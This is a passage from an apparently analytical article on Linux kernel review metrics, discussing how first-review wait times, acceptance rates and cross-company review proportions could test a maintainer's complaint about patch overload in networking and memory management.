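The time an author waits for a first review would be a more direct test of Stoakes's complaint, and measuring it does not depend on labels. If patches are arriving faster than reviewers can handle them, the wait should grow. The measure would have to exclude automated replies, and a longer wait could also mean that reviewers had less time, as Stoakes did from the spring. Comparing waits in the core and misc sections before and after 10 November might show how much his departure delayed other contributors.

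Acceptance rates are harder to interpret. Networking received about 150 patches each working day in the 7.1 cycle, or 750 a week, while its core maintainers merged about 168 changes a week. The gap overstates how many patches they rejected, because the 750 includes repeat versions of the same patch and patches meant for other maintainers. Tracking each series until it was merged or dropped would avoid this problem. If newcomers' acceptance rate fell while established developers' rate held steady, the cause could be more slop or stricter reviewing of newcomers.

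Networking also tracks the proportion of changes reviewed by someone at a different company from the author. It was 53% over the year to 29 March 2026, according to the list's automated statistics (netdev, 2026). Kicinski reported 42.9% for the 7.1 cycle, the lowest he had recorded. A similar proportion could be calculated for memory management from the Reviewed-by tags on merged mm patches, whether or not anyone disclosed using AI.
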